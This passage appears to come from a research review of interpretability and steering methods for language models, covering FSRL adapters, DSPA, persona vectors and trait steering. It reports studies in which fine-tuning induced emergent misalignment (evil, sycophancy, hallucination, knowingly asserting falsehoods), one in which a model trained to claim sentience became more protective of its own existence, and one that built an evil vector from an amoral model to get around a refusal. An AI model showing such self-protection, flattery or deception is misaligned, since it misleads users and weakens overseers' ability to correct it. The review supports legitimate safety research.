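The training data, a version of the UltraFeedback collection, pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. A reward model, a network that predicts ratings, scored the answers, so the data reflect human preferences only indirectly. The loss comes from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a method that developers normally use to train the model's own weights. For one pair it is

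loss = −log σ(10 × (p − r) − 5)

Here p is the average log-probability per token that the model gives the preferred answer, r is the same for the rejected answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging per token keeps an answer's length from deciding the comparison. If p is −1.0 and r is −1.2, the gap p − r is 0.2, the expression in σ equals −3, and the loss is about 3.05. Widening the gap to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69, while a gap of zero gives a loss of 5.01.

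The unsteered 2B model had an average loss of 6.99 on held-out pairs, and the adapter reduced it to 2.58. Ferrao and colleagues also tested a fixed difference-in-means vector, which they made from 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and added at every token. Its best loss was 5.64, or 5.39 when they computed the difference in the autoencoder's features. Most of the adapter's advantage therefore seems to depend on coefficients that vary with the text.

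### Switching off style and alignment

To find out which features accounted for the trained adapter's effect, Ferrao and colleagues gave each feature's label to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and asked, as separate yes-or-no questions, whether the feature is related to alignment and whether it is related to formatting, which they call style. Alignment covers morality, honesty, flattery, power-seeking, violence, refusal and planning. Formatting covers punctuation, spacing, lists, headings, code layout, length and markers of tone. They then set the adapter's changes to zero for one group at a time, left the rest in place, and measured the loss again.

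| Adapter's steering | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Style features off | 5.12 (+2.54) | 3.21 (+0.75) |
| Alignment features off | 2.63 (+0.05) | 2.67 (+0.21) |

Because the groups differ in size, Ferrao and colleagues also compared the rise in loss per feature. On the 2B model, 23.55% of the labeled features count as style and 17.05% as alignment. The total rise for style is 50.8 times the rise for alignment. Dividing by the ratio of group sizes, 1.38, makes it about 37 times as large per feature. This figure is imprecise because the rise for alignment, 0.05, is the difference between two rounded numbers, but the gap is clearly large. On the 9B model, the same calculation gives nearly 6, although an appendix lists the ratio as 4.83.

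An earlier version of the paper shows how little the coefficients could have told a reader. For that version, Ferrao and colleagues trained an adapter that could only raise features, and they counted how often it used each group. On preferred answers, style features made up 24.43% of the active features in the unsteered model and about 25.1% of the features that the adapter steered. For alignment features, the shares were 17.59% and about 15.9%. Those figures suggest that the adapter leaned slightly toward style. The two versions use different adapters, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But in any adapter, how often a feature is used doesn't measure its effect, because later layers may ignore a large change and respond strongly to a small one.

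Switching off a group of features removes only that group's terms and leaves the model and the texts unchanged, so the removal caused the rise in loss. Removing whole groups also reduces the risk that redundant features hide one another's effects. On this evidence, the statement "the adapter lowers the loss mainly through features labeled as style" passes the removal test on the 2B model and, less decisively, on the 9B model.

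Turning off the style features in the 2B model loses 58% of the total improvement of 4.41, and turning off the alignment features loses 1%. The rest depends on features in neither group, or on combinations of features that removing one group at a time can't separate. Counting features may be the wrong way to correct for group size. In the unsteered 2B model, style features account for 46% to 53% of total feature activation on three benchmarks, about twice their share of the dictionary. Some of their importance may come from being so active, and turning off random sets of equally active features would show how much.

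Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that could not use style features. On the 2B model, the new adapter reached a loss of 3.90, well below the 5.12 that resulted from removing style features from the finished adapter. It therefore achieved 70% of the original improvement without style features. The first adapter depended heavily on style, but the training objective did not require it to, so a claim that preference training must work through formatting would fail the uniqueness test.

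### What the groups contain

The finding is about groups of labels that a language model, DeepSeek, put together, so the sorting needs checking. One of the researchers classified 300 randomly chosen labels for each question without seeing DeepSeek's answers. The researchers measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Model and group | Agreement | Called positive by both | By DeepSeek only | By the person only |
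|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 0.448 | 27 | 22 | 24 |
| 2B, style | 0.764 | 69 | 5 | 25 |
| 9B, alignment | 0.548 | 27 | 24 | 11 |
| 9B, style | 0.461 | 23 | 5 | 44 |

Plain accuracy is higher, at 84.7% for alignment on the 2B model, but answering "not alignment" every time would have scored 83%. The person judged that nearly half of the features in the alignment group did not belong there, and the group missed nearly half of the features that the person thought did belong.

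To test whether such errors could account for their result, Ferrao and colleagues assumed that all the wrongly included features contributed nothing to the loss. This reduces the ratio from 36.78 to 21.73 on the 2B model and from 4.83 to 3.11 on the 9B model. The test does not account for missed features. On the 9B model, DeepSeek missed 44 of the 67 features that the person counted as style, so "style off" probably left most of the style steering on. The true effect of style on that model could therefore be considerably larger, which makes the two model sizes hard to compare.

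The person also saw only the labels. An agreement of 0.764 means that DeepSeek sorted the labels much as a person would, and it would be just as high if the labels were wrong. They came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of automatically written labels, without scores for how well they predict a feature's activity. The "alignment" group includes features for deception and flattery as well as honesty, so its small effect doesn't show that the adapter ignored honesty. Features with quite different labels may also contribute to making an answer honest.

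Individual features are even harder to interpret. Ferrao and colleagues found no clear theme among the features that the earlier 2B adapter steered most. The five with the highest average values included "Programming language syntax and structure" and "Seasonal and environmental factors in plants". The 9B adapter's top features are also hard to interpret.

The labels were a poor guide to the 2B model's behavior in its sample answers. Ferrao and colleagues asked the model about Broadway actors, the names of US states and the music of the 1920s. The same five features topped the list each time, led by "Legal proceedings and evidence terms", with "Formal mathematical notation symbols" third. The answers had few spaces between words, stray formatting marks and occasional switches into other languages. One began "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers". Ferrao and colleagues interpret the recurring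 features as a formatting mask that the adapter applies regardless of topic. This may be right, but nobody given the five labels beforehand would have expected the missing spaces.

### A substitute that reaches the same loss

The garbled answers matter because Ferrao and colleagues present their adapter as a transparent proxy for ordinary preference training. In the earlier version, they offered the style finding as a direct mechanism for the high ranking of a SimPO-trained model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

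There is a reasonable case for using the adapter as a proxy for the fully trained model, since both have the same starting point and objective. Ferrao and colleagues also prove that, in a small region around any activation, the adapter's effect equals a restricted form of the low-rank weight changes that developers often use for fine-tuning. But the equivalent weight change varies by input, whereas ordinary training makes one change for all inputs. The proof also shows only that the two methods can represent similar changes, so they may still learn different ones.

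The paper's benchmarks suggest that the adapter does not reproduce the effects of full training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the fully trained 9B model scored 77.78 and the model with the adapter scored 0.00, at a similar preference loss. On open-ended questions, the adapter lowered the win rate, the share of answers that a judge prefers to a reference answer, from 34.71% to 0.20%, although preference training is supposed to raise it.

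Meng, Xia and Chen report in *SimPO* that ordinary SimPO training raised Gemma-2-9B's length-corrected win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its score on a version of GSM8K went from 87.4 to 88.0. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports a similar win rate, 73.08%, for the same model and method. Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* adds that the trained model's answers were about 17% longer, so its presentation did change. Longer answers are unlikely to account for the whole gain, since the win rate is corrected for length, but it isn't corrected for headings or lists.

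Those comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because the public Gemma model was trained on a version of UltraFeedback prepared for Gemma-2, while Ferrao and colleagues list one prepared for Llama-3. Full training can also damage mathematical ability. Meng and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made Llama-3 better at chat but worse at GSM8K. In the earlier version of FSRL, full training lowered the 2B model's score from 53.15 to 4.40, close to the final adapter's 7.05. The proxy might therefore resemble the original in its loss of mathematical ability on the smaller model, but it clearly does not on the larger one.

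The loss function allows this divergence because it depends only on the gap between p and r. A model with p = −5.0 and r = −5.2 has the same loss as one with p = −1.0 and r = −1.2, but the first gives a typical token of the preferred answer a probability of about 0.7%, and the second about 37%. Training also uses finished answers, so the model never has to generate one. An adapter can learn to rank existing text correctly while becoming unable to produce any, and the loss does not measure this failure.

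Even two adapters can part ways at the same loss. Ferrao and colleagues compared their final 2B design with earlier ones:

| Adapter on the 2B model | Loss | Features changed per token | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version | 2.58 | 95 | 7.05 |
| Earlier version with a threshold | 2.60 | 360 | 44.05 |
| Earlier version that only raises features | 2.71 | 930 | 30.40 |

The first two differ by 0.02 in loss and 37 points in mathematics. The final version used a different autoencoder and kept feature values from going below zero, and one or both of these changes evidently affected what the adapter learned. Adapters with similar losses can therefore act differently on the same model at the same layer, so a similar loss gives very little reason to think that full training, which changes every layer, does what the adapter does.

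The style finding doesn't fully explain the adapter's failure in mathematics either. If exaggerated formatting were the whole cause, training the adapter without style features should restore its accuracy. On the 9B model, the GSM8K score rose from 0.00 to 18.57, still far below the fully trained model. On the 2B model, it fell from 7.05 to 1.97. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that style features are central to the smaller model's computation but only interfere with the larger one's, and they cite the larger share of activation that these features carry in the 2B model. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing opposite results on two models, so it should be tested by predicting the result on a third.

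A simplified stand-in may contain features and circuits that the original lacks, or lack ones that the original contains, even when their outputs agree. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. A developer who found no circuit for deception in the stand-in could not conclude that the original had none. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) demonstrates a related failure in small transformers. The researchers simplified parts of each model, for example by projecting the vectors that attention compares onto a few dimensions. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but diverged on new kinds, where they often did worse. With FSRL, the familiar data are the preference pairs, and the stand-in diverges from the original on mathematics and open-ended writing.

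So the group ablation supports a causal claim about the adapter. It also supports a weaker claim about the data, that UltraFeedback's preferences can be satisfied to a large extent by changing features with formatting labels. Someone who collects preference data could act on that. But the ablation doesn't show that full training changes those features. To test this, researchers could apply the same removal test to a fully trained model. They would run the original and trained models on the same texts, find which features became more or less active, reverse the changes in the style group, and see whether the loss rises.

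Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) did something like the first half in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six preference methods, including SimPO, and compared activations before and after training. SimPO largely preserved the arrangement of features, and a linear detector could separate preferred from rejected answers about as well as before. Other methods rotated or weakened shared features, and the effects varied between model families. Sinha and colleagues did not sort features into style and alignment, and they call their work diagnostic because they removed nothing, so their results neither confirm nor refute a shift toward formatting. But the results make it risky to assume that one account of preference training will fit every method and model.

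### Editing features without a trained policy

A later method, *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use an adapter. It counts how often each feature of a late layer is active in preferred and in rejected answers, and averages the difference separately for different kinds of prompt, which an autoencoder at an earlier layer identifies. This produces a fixed table that links prompt features to answer features. For a new prompt, the system takes the 32 most frequent prompt features, looks up the 16 answer features that the table associates most strongly with rejected answers, and turns those down wherever they are active.

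DSPA never optimizes a preference loss, so it cannot learn the shortcuts that FSRL's adapter learned, and its results are much less erratic. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark where another model scores responses out of ten, DSPA raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 4.39 to 5.02. DPO, a standard method that trains the model's weights, reached 5.05. DSPA hardly changed multiple-choice scores, but on a second open-ended benchmark Gemma-2-9B's win rate fell slightly, from 21.12% to 20.00%.

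Wedgwood and colleagues also labeled the features involved, and they contrast their results with FSRL's reliance on formatting. Of the 50 features that DSPA most tends to turn down on Gemma-2-9B, they classified 34 as discourse, such as polite openings, hedges and transitions, and one as structure. A random sample of 50 contained 15 discourse features and six structure features. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, since FSRL's question about formatting had no separate category for discourse, and DSPA edits layer 39 of the 9B model instead of layer 12. Still, a reader would conclude from FSRL's labeled features that these preference data reward formatting, and from DSPA's that they reward conversational manner.

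Wedgwood and colleagues' system can log which feature it edited at which token, but they warn against treating an edited feature as a complete causal explanation of the text. The feature labels also warrant caution. Feature 10776, the second most strongly turned down, was labeled "Questions or statements involving illegal or clearly harmful activities" in an autoencoder that they had trained further on conversations. In the public autoencoder they started from, the automatic label for the feature with the same number was "Hedging or clarification language expressing uncertainty or confusion".

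## Predicting what fine-tuning will do from trait directions

Ferrao and colleagues trained an adapter first and then used feature labels to work out what it had done. Persona vectors allow a harder test, which is to predict the effect of training before it happens. A researcher can make a vector for a trait, measure how far a set of training data lies along it, then train the model and check whether the trait appears. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and their results are probably the best evidence that labeled directions can carry true information about an adaptation.

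### From a description to a vector

The pipeline starts with a trait's name and a short description. For example, "evil" is described as actively seeking to harm and manipulate humans and cause them suffering. A language model uses these to write five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), 40 questions and a scoring rubric. One question is about what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash.

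The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the other half are for testing. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the pipeline discards answers that missed their intended trait level, such as an answer meant to be evil that scored below 50. It then makes a contrastive-prompt vector from the activations over the words of the remaining answers.

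Chen and colleagues focused mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also checked that the vectors produce the traits, which Han and colleagues did not report doing for the *Steer2Adapt* traits. Adding the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

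### Forecasts from activations and from data

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on eight kinds of data. Three kinds displayed one of the traits openly. The other five contained mistakes in medical advice, computer code, grade-school math, harder math or arguments for opinions. Each kind came in a normal version and two versions of increasing severity. Surprisingly, training on wrong answers to math problems made the models more evil and sycophantic as well as more prone to hallucinate. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault produces bad behavior in unrelated conversations.

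For each trained model, they measured

shift = v · (average activation after training − average activation before)

where v is the persona vector scaled to length one, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. They took the activations at the last token of each test question, before the model had written any of its answer. Suppose v is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and training changes the average activation from (1, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 1). The difference is (1, −1, 1) and the shift is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The second number also changed, but the shift leaves it out because v has a zero there.

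Across the trained models, the shift along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the answers showed that trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97 depending on the trait and the model. A vector made from role-play about lost wallets was therefore a good measure of how training on math mistakes had changed a model.

That reading comes after training. To forecast the result beforehand, Chen and colleagues used the projection difference:

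projection difference = average of v · (activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer)

The average is over the training examples. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on an answer the model would have written anyway should change the model very little. This number was a good predictor of which traits each dataset would induce.

They repeated the test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. They trained one model on the examples with the highest projection differences, one on those with the lowest, and one on a random set. Training on examples with high differences strengthened the trait, and training on those with low differences usually weakened it. This held even after another language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait, so the vectors detected something that a reader of the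 data would tend to miss.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried a similar screen on OASST1, a set of conversations written by people. Training a base model on all of the English data raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then trained the base model on only the 5% of examples ranked safest by a simple projection onto the evil vector. That model also scored 67 on the benchmark, with an evil score of 0.8. The evil scores are all low, but getting the full benchmark gain from so little data is useful.

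### What a successful forecast supports

Forecasts like these are better evidence for a label than a plausible interpretation of coefficients. Han and colleagues interpreted their recipes after the search, but a projection difference is fixed before training starts. If high-scoring data had made the models kinder, that would have been evidence against the label "evil".

A forecast can be right without explaining anything. A barometer predicts rain because air pressure falls as bad weather approaches, and someone can use one for years without knowing how clouds form. Unlike a barometer, persona vectors can also be used to change what they predict. Chen and colleagues subtracted the vectors from trained models and reduced the unwanted traits, though the models also became less capable. They got better results by adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards.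 Their explanation is that the added vector already pushes the model toward a trait such as evil, so training changes the model less in that direction.

This is causal evidence, though a simpler account may explain part of the result. A model trained with the evil vector switched on has adapted to its presence, so switching it off works a little like steering away from evil. Either way, the experiment shows that the direction affects the outcome, but not why training on wrong arithmetic should move a model along it.

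Beckmann and Butlin offer a possible reason in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual mind in a language model. They call persona vectors gateway features. On their account, the paths that lead to evil behavior already exist in the weights, and shifting the model along the evil direction fits the training data more efficiently than learning the narrow fault alone.

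If that explanation were complete, the main change from training should lie close to a persona vector. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Its method learns a single dictionary of directions for a model before and after fine-tuning, to find what the training changed. In a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, the direction most responsible for misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.171 with a "toxic persona" direction and 0.175 with a "refusal persona" direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, 0.17 is about ten times the typical value for random directions. But its square is only 0.03, so about 97% of the direction's squared length is perpendicular to each persona direction. *Delta-Crosscoder* treats the overlap as support for the persona reading and suggests that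 its direction combines several finer ones. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that a persona vector can detect a change without capturing most of it.

### Where the forecasts fail

Kowal and colleagues also showed mathematically what a projection difference leaves out. A fuller estimate of how a training example affects a trait compares the weight change that training on the example would produce with the weight change that would raise the trait's score on a test question, and corrects for the curvature of the training loss. This estimate reduces to the projection difference only if one drops the curvature correction and ignores how weights and activations are connected on the training example and on the test question, which leaves a comparison of activations alone. The discarded part would describe how training on a math problem affects the answer to a question about revenge, which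 an explanation of emergent misalignment would need.

Their experiments fit this analysis. They mixed equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, ranked them by several methods, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained. Projection worked well when the data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and opinion data did for the evil trait. It was much less reliable on math mistakes, where the simplest version, which doesn't use the model's own answer, sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. The fuller estimate was more accurate but took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference.

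Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a clearer limit in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained models on false answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness in each subject. Before training, they projected the data onto eight persona vectors. Within each subject, the projection onto "dishonesty" rose with the level of wrongness (median rank correlation 0.80). Across all 20 datasets, however, its correlation with how misaligned the trained models became was only 0.05, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. The trait whose name best describes false answers was therefore useless for comparing subjects, and nobody could have known from the names that machiavellianism would do better.

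They then taught Qwen3.6-27B single false facts, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union, using two kinds of dataset. To write the first kind, they told a model to give incorrect answers based on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model it knew this to be true. They deleted these instructions before training, so both datasets contained only ordinary questions and answers with the same false claim. The first kind produced more misalignment on at least 11 of the 12 facts.

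The persona vectors distinguished both datasets from true ones. Both scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but they scored about the same as each other on those traits and on evil. In a closer comparison of seven facts, only sycophancy was reliably higher in the more harmful dataset for every fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues do not count this as a success, because the instruction to assert a claim without qualification is already rather compliant, and the vector may have been responding to that.

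The damage instead tracked how strongly the trained model still represented the true fact, as measured by a separate truthfulness detector. For the first kind of dataset, this correlated at 0.96 with misaligned answers on one set of test questions, apart from one outlier about Pluto. The models that became misaligned were the ones that asserted something they still represented as false. None of the eight traits corresponds to that condition, and a list of labeled directions can make predictions only from the concepts it includes. The truthfulness measurement can't screen data either, because it is possible only after training.

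### Does one trait's vector predict other traits?

Chen and colleagues checked this by correlating the shift along each vector with the other traits. These mismatched correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.86, compared with 0.76 to 0.97 for the matching ones. The difference supports their conclusion that the vectors are specific to their traits. But the ranges overlap, and a mismatched correlation of 0.86 means that the shift along a vector accounts for 74% of the variation in a different trait.

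If the severe version of a dataset raises evil, sycophancy and hallucination together, any direction that tracks severity will predict all three. A stricter test would use datasets that raise one trait and lower another, or would first remove the change the traits have in common and then measure how well each vector still predicts its own trait.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how often traits move together. They pushed three models toward each of 24 traits, using fine-tuning and other methods, and scored every resulting model on all 24. On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target. Some of these changes were not what the target trait's name would suggest. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to claim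 that it is sentient made it more protective of its own existence.

They also compared ways of forecasting these side effects of fine-tuning:

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the observed changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average change in runs that targeted other traits | 0.58 |
| A system prompt asking for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning from the trait definitions | about 0.35 at best |
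| Fine-tuning on data with no particular trait | 0.34 |
| How strongly the traits go together in people | 0.32 |

The forecasts from Claude and from human psychology are close to what a reader could predict from the trait names. Both were clearly better than nothing, so the ordinary meanings of the names carry some information about how a model will change. But the second forecast did better than either, even though it was made without using the trait that the training targeted. It had the advantage of using results from other training runs, which Claude never saw. Even so, much of what fine-tuning does to a model's character evidently has little to do with the targeted trait.

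In Qwen3.5-9B, this general drift pointed toward the base model, the version before training as an assistant, and its correlation with the difference between the two versions was 0.88. In an earlier round of the project, Hunter and colleagues compared the directions in which fine-tuning for 24 traits moved a model's activations, and all 276 pairs of directions pointed partly the same way.

Drift of this kind could easily show up along several trait directions at once. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used seven of Chen and colleagues' traits to examine a model fine-tuned on advice from people. The model moved 2.4 standard deviations toward impolite, 2.1 toward apathetic, 1.6 toward humorous and 1.5 toward evil. The shift toward evil seems more likely to reflect bluntness than malice, because people probably give blunter advice than an AI assistant does and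 the evil vector probably includes some bluntness. The paper sensibly calls its named directions "operational readouts" and warns against treating them as independent psychological assessments.

### Fifty-three traits in two models

Assistants normally avoid evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so these traits have plenty of room to increase. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the pipeline to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, including traits of a good therapist and of a useful agent. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. It is intractable if it starts below 70 and steering barely changes it, or if the model does not produce the examples needed to make a vector.

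| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 |

The table omits evil for gpt-oss-20b because that model refused to write any evil examples. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The largest gains came from traits like hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

A single vector per trait therefore controls some traits well and others poorly. The small gains for natural traits may only reflect scores that were already near the top. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the negative direction, so a patience vector might still be effective at making a model impatient. They also did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same size, and they describe their claims as behavioral rather than mechanistic.

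The refusal over evil shows a weakness in the pipeline. Zeng and colleagues made the evil vector from a publicly available version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original model. At the best setting, the average evil score rose to about 62, with wide variation between answers. Failure to extract a vector is therefore no evidence that a model lacks the direction, and extraction may fail on the very models with the strongest safety training.

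The most relevant result for mixing labeled directions comes from Zeng and colleagues, who added two vectors at once to Qwen3-8B, each at full strength, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits were expressed in 64 pairs, and one trait dominated in 67. In the remaining 40, all pairs of steerable traits, both traits fell by more than 20 points from the level each had reached alone. Two full-strength vectors change the activation a lot, so some of these failures might disappear at lower strengths. Still, they show that adding two vectors does not always combine their behaviors, and that a coefficient measured for one trait alone may mean something different in a mix.

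### Vectors from other stages of training and other personas

Fine-tuning can move a model along a trait direction only if that direction already exists. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for when such directions form. They used copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model at that stage doesn't follow instructions, so they had it continue passages about a character called Alex, who was either malicious or kind.

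Vectors extracted after 0.22% of pretraining already worked. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of random vectors of the same size and vectors made after shuffling the examples' labels, both of which had almost no effect. The early vectors also steered the finished assistant, although later ones generally worked better. This supports one part of the gateway account, since the directions exist long before anyone fine-tunes the model.

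A trait can have more than one direction. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also made the evil vector in three ways from the finished base model, using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. All three vectors raised evil scores by similar amounts, averaging 10 to 13 points, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. They also produced somewhat different kinds of evil. The vector from descriptions led to more attacks on people who pose a challenge, while the one from dialogues led to more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. "Evil" is a fair name for each vector, but a reader who sees only that name and a coefficient can't tell which kind of evil is meant.

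A trait's direction can also change within a single model, depending on the role the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, extracted trait vectors again after prompting the model to adopt various personas. The representation of assertiveness, for instance, differed between personas. These differences were consistent across traits and corresponded to differences in how well the vectors worked for steering and detection.

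Chen and colleagues extracted their vectors from the original assistant and used them to measure traits in fine-tuned models whose character had changed, sometimes drastically. Their high correlations show that these measurements remained useful on the models they trained. But a model whose character has changed drastically might also represent evil differently, and the old vector could then miss a change that it would have caught in a milder case. Researchers could test this by extracting each vector again from the fine-tuned model and checking whether the old and new vectors identify the same answers as showing the trait.

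## What a contrast between prompts picks up

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three vectors for evil produced different kinds of evil because they came from different kinds of text. Every contrastive-prompt vector depends on its source text. A "generosity" vector, made from prompts to be generous and prompts to be selfish, includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers. Besides generosity, that may include tone, vocabulary, length and how much the model is playing a character.

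### What the subtraction keeps

If each of these properties has its own direction in activation space, as the linear representation hypothesis supposes, the vector is

v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + Δ₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction for one property, and each Δ is the difference in the average amount of that property between the two sets. Suppose the generous answers average 2 more units of generosity, 1.5 more of warm tone and 1 more of answer length, and the three directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Generosity then accounts for 4 / (4 + 2.25 + 1), or 55%, of the vector's squared length.

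Adding more questions only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture. Averaging removes accidental differences, such as one generous answer that happened to be long, but keeps any difference that recurs in most pairs.

Better-matched prompts help. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method for building contrasts automatically, lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as ways in which the two sides often differ. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of safety in models with assigned personalities, uses 200 researcher-written sentence pairs for each Big Five trait, each matched for length, topic and sentence structure. Matching is harder when the model writes the answers, as it does for persona vectors, because the researcher controls only the prompts. It is also unclear how much matching is desirable. Generous people often speak warmly, so a generosity vector with no warmth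 in it might leave out part of what people mean by "generous".

In bad cases, the unwanted difference can make up most of the vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model must say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If nearly all the model's failures are on contradictions, its successes will mostly be cases where the sentence follows. Subtracting the failures from the successes to isolate good reasoning will then produce a vector that mostly captures the difference between the two answers. Adding that vector pushes the model toward one answer regardless of the sentences.

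### Playing a character

Prompting a model to be a character also makes it role-play, and role-playing itself affects the activations. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare Gemma-3-4B's default assistant with four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The characters kept many of the assistant's features. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five speakers. The speakers differed mainly in features for tone and subject matter, such as "teacher" or "childlike".

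Two other features seem to mark the act of playing a character. The first was active in 7.7% of the assistant's samples and in 91% to 100% of each character's. When Danilov and colleagues turned both features down, the model sounded like an assistant trying to portray a character instead of speaking as the character. They call the state of speaking as the character Immersive Simulation Mode. A vector made by subtracting the default assistant from a character would probably contain some of this mode, whatever the character's traits.

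The prompts in *Steer2Adapt* assign a character on both sides, so much of the acting should cancel, but it cancels completely only if both characters require the same amount of acting. The second of the two features was active in 45% of samples for the teacher, the character most like the assistant in style, and in at least 97.5% for the other three. An assistant normally behaves more like a conscientious person than a careless one, so a conscientiousness vector may push the model away from acting as well as toward care.

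### Altruism in money games

To find out whether a trait vector changes what a model does or only how it writes, researchers need tasks where they can score the two separately. Games with money are useful because each response contains a decision and a justification. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made vectors for altruism and forgiveness and tested them on Qwen 2.5-7B.

For altruism, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as donating to charity and helping coworkers. They paired each dilemma with five prompts for altruistic answers and five for self-interested ones, which gave 500 combinations. The remaining steps were much like Chen and colleagues' pipeline. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge and filter the answers, and took the vector from layer 20 of 28.

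The model played six games. In the Dictator Game, it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the Trust Game, the other player receives three times what the model sends and decides how much to return. In the Apology Game, the model has already cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. The other two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about overfishing a shared lake.

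Sun and Zhang used three measures: GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how altruistic the whole response was, the projection of the model's activations onto the vector, and the model's choice, such as how many dollars it gave.

By the third measure, the altruism vector's effect matched its label. The average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 without steering to as much as $55 with a coefficient of 3. The model's justifications also changed. "Utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a coefficient of −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at 3. "Kind" was absent at −3, almost absent without steering, and appeared 1.1 times per response at 3. A change in vocabulary alone would not lead the model to give away more than half its money.

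In the Apology Game, the rating tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5, but the amount offered rose by only half. Part of this gap may come from the scales, since any offer that starts above $33 can't triple when the limit is $100. Part may also come from damage to the model. At high coefficients, the researchers saw grandiose language, switches between English and Chinese, and justifications that didn't match the choices. They based most of their analysis on coefficients between −3 and 3.

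Negative coefficients had weak and inconsistent effects. The model became slightly more selfish as the coefficient fell to about −2, but below that it offered more in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. Without any prompt, its responses already resembled those it gave when prompted to be selfish, so there may have been little altruism to remove. Sun and Zhang also suggest that selfishness may lie along a different direction. Under either explanation, a reader can't treat a negative altruism coefficient as an equal amount of selfishness.

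### Sounding forgiving

The forgiveness vector is a clearer case of a label that fits the model's prose better than its choices. Sun and Zhang tested it in eight scenarios, most involving a player who has behaved badly. In one, the other player has taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. In another, the model chooses between a partner who usually returns a fair share and one who usually keeps everything.

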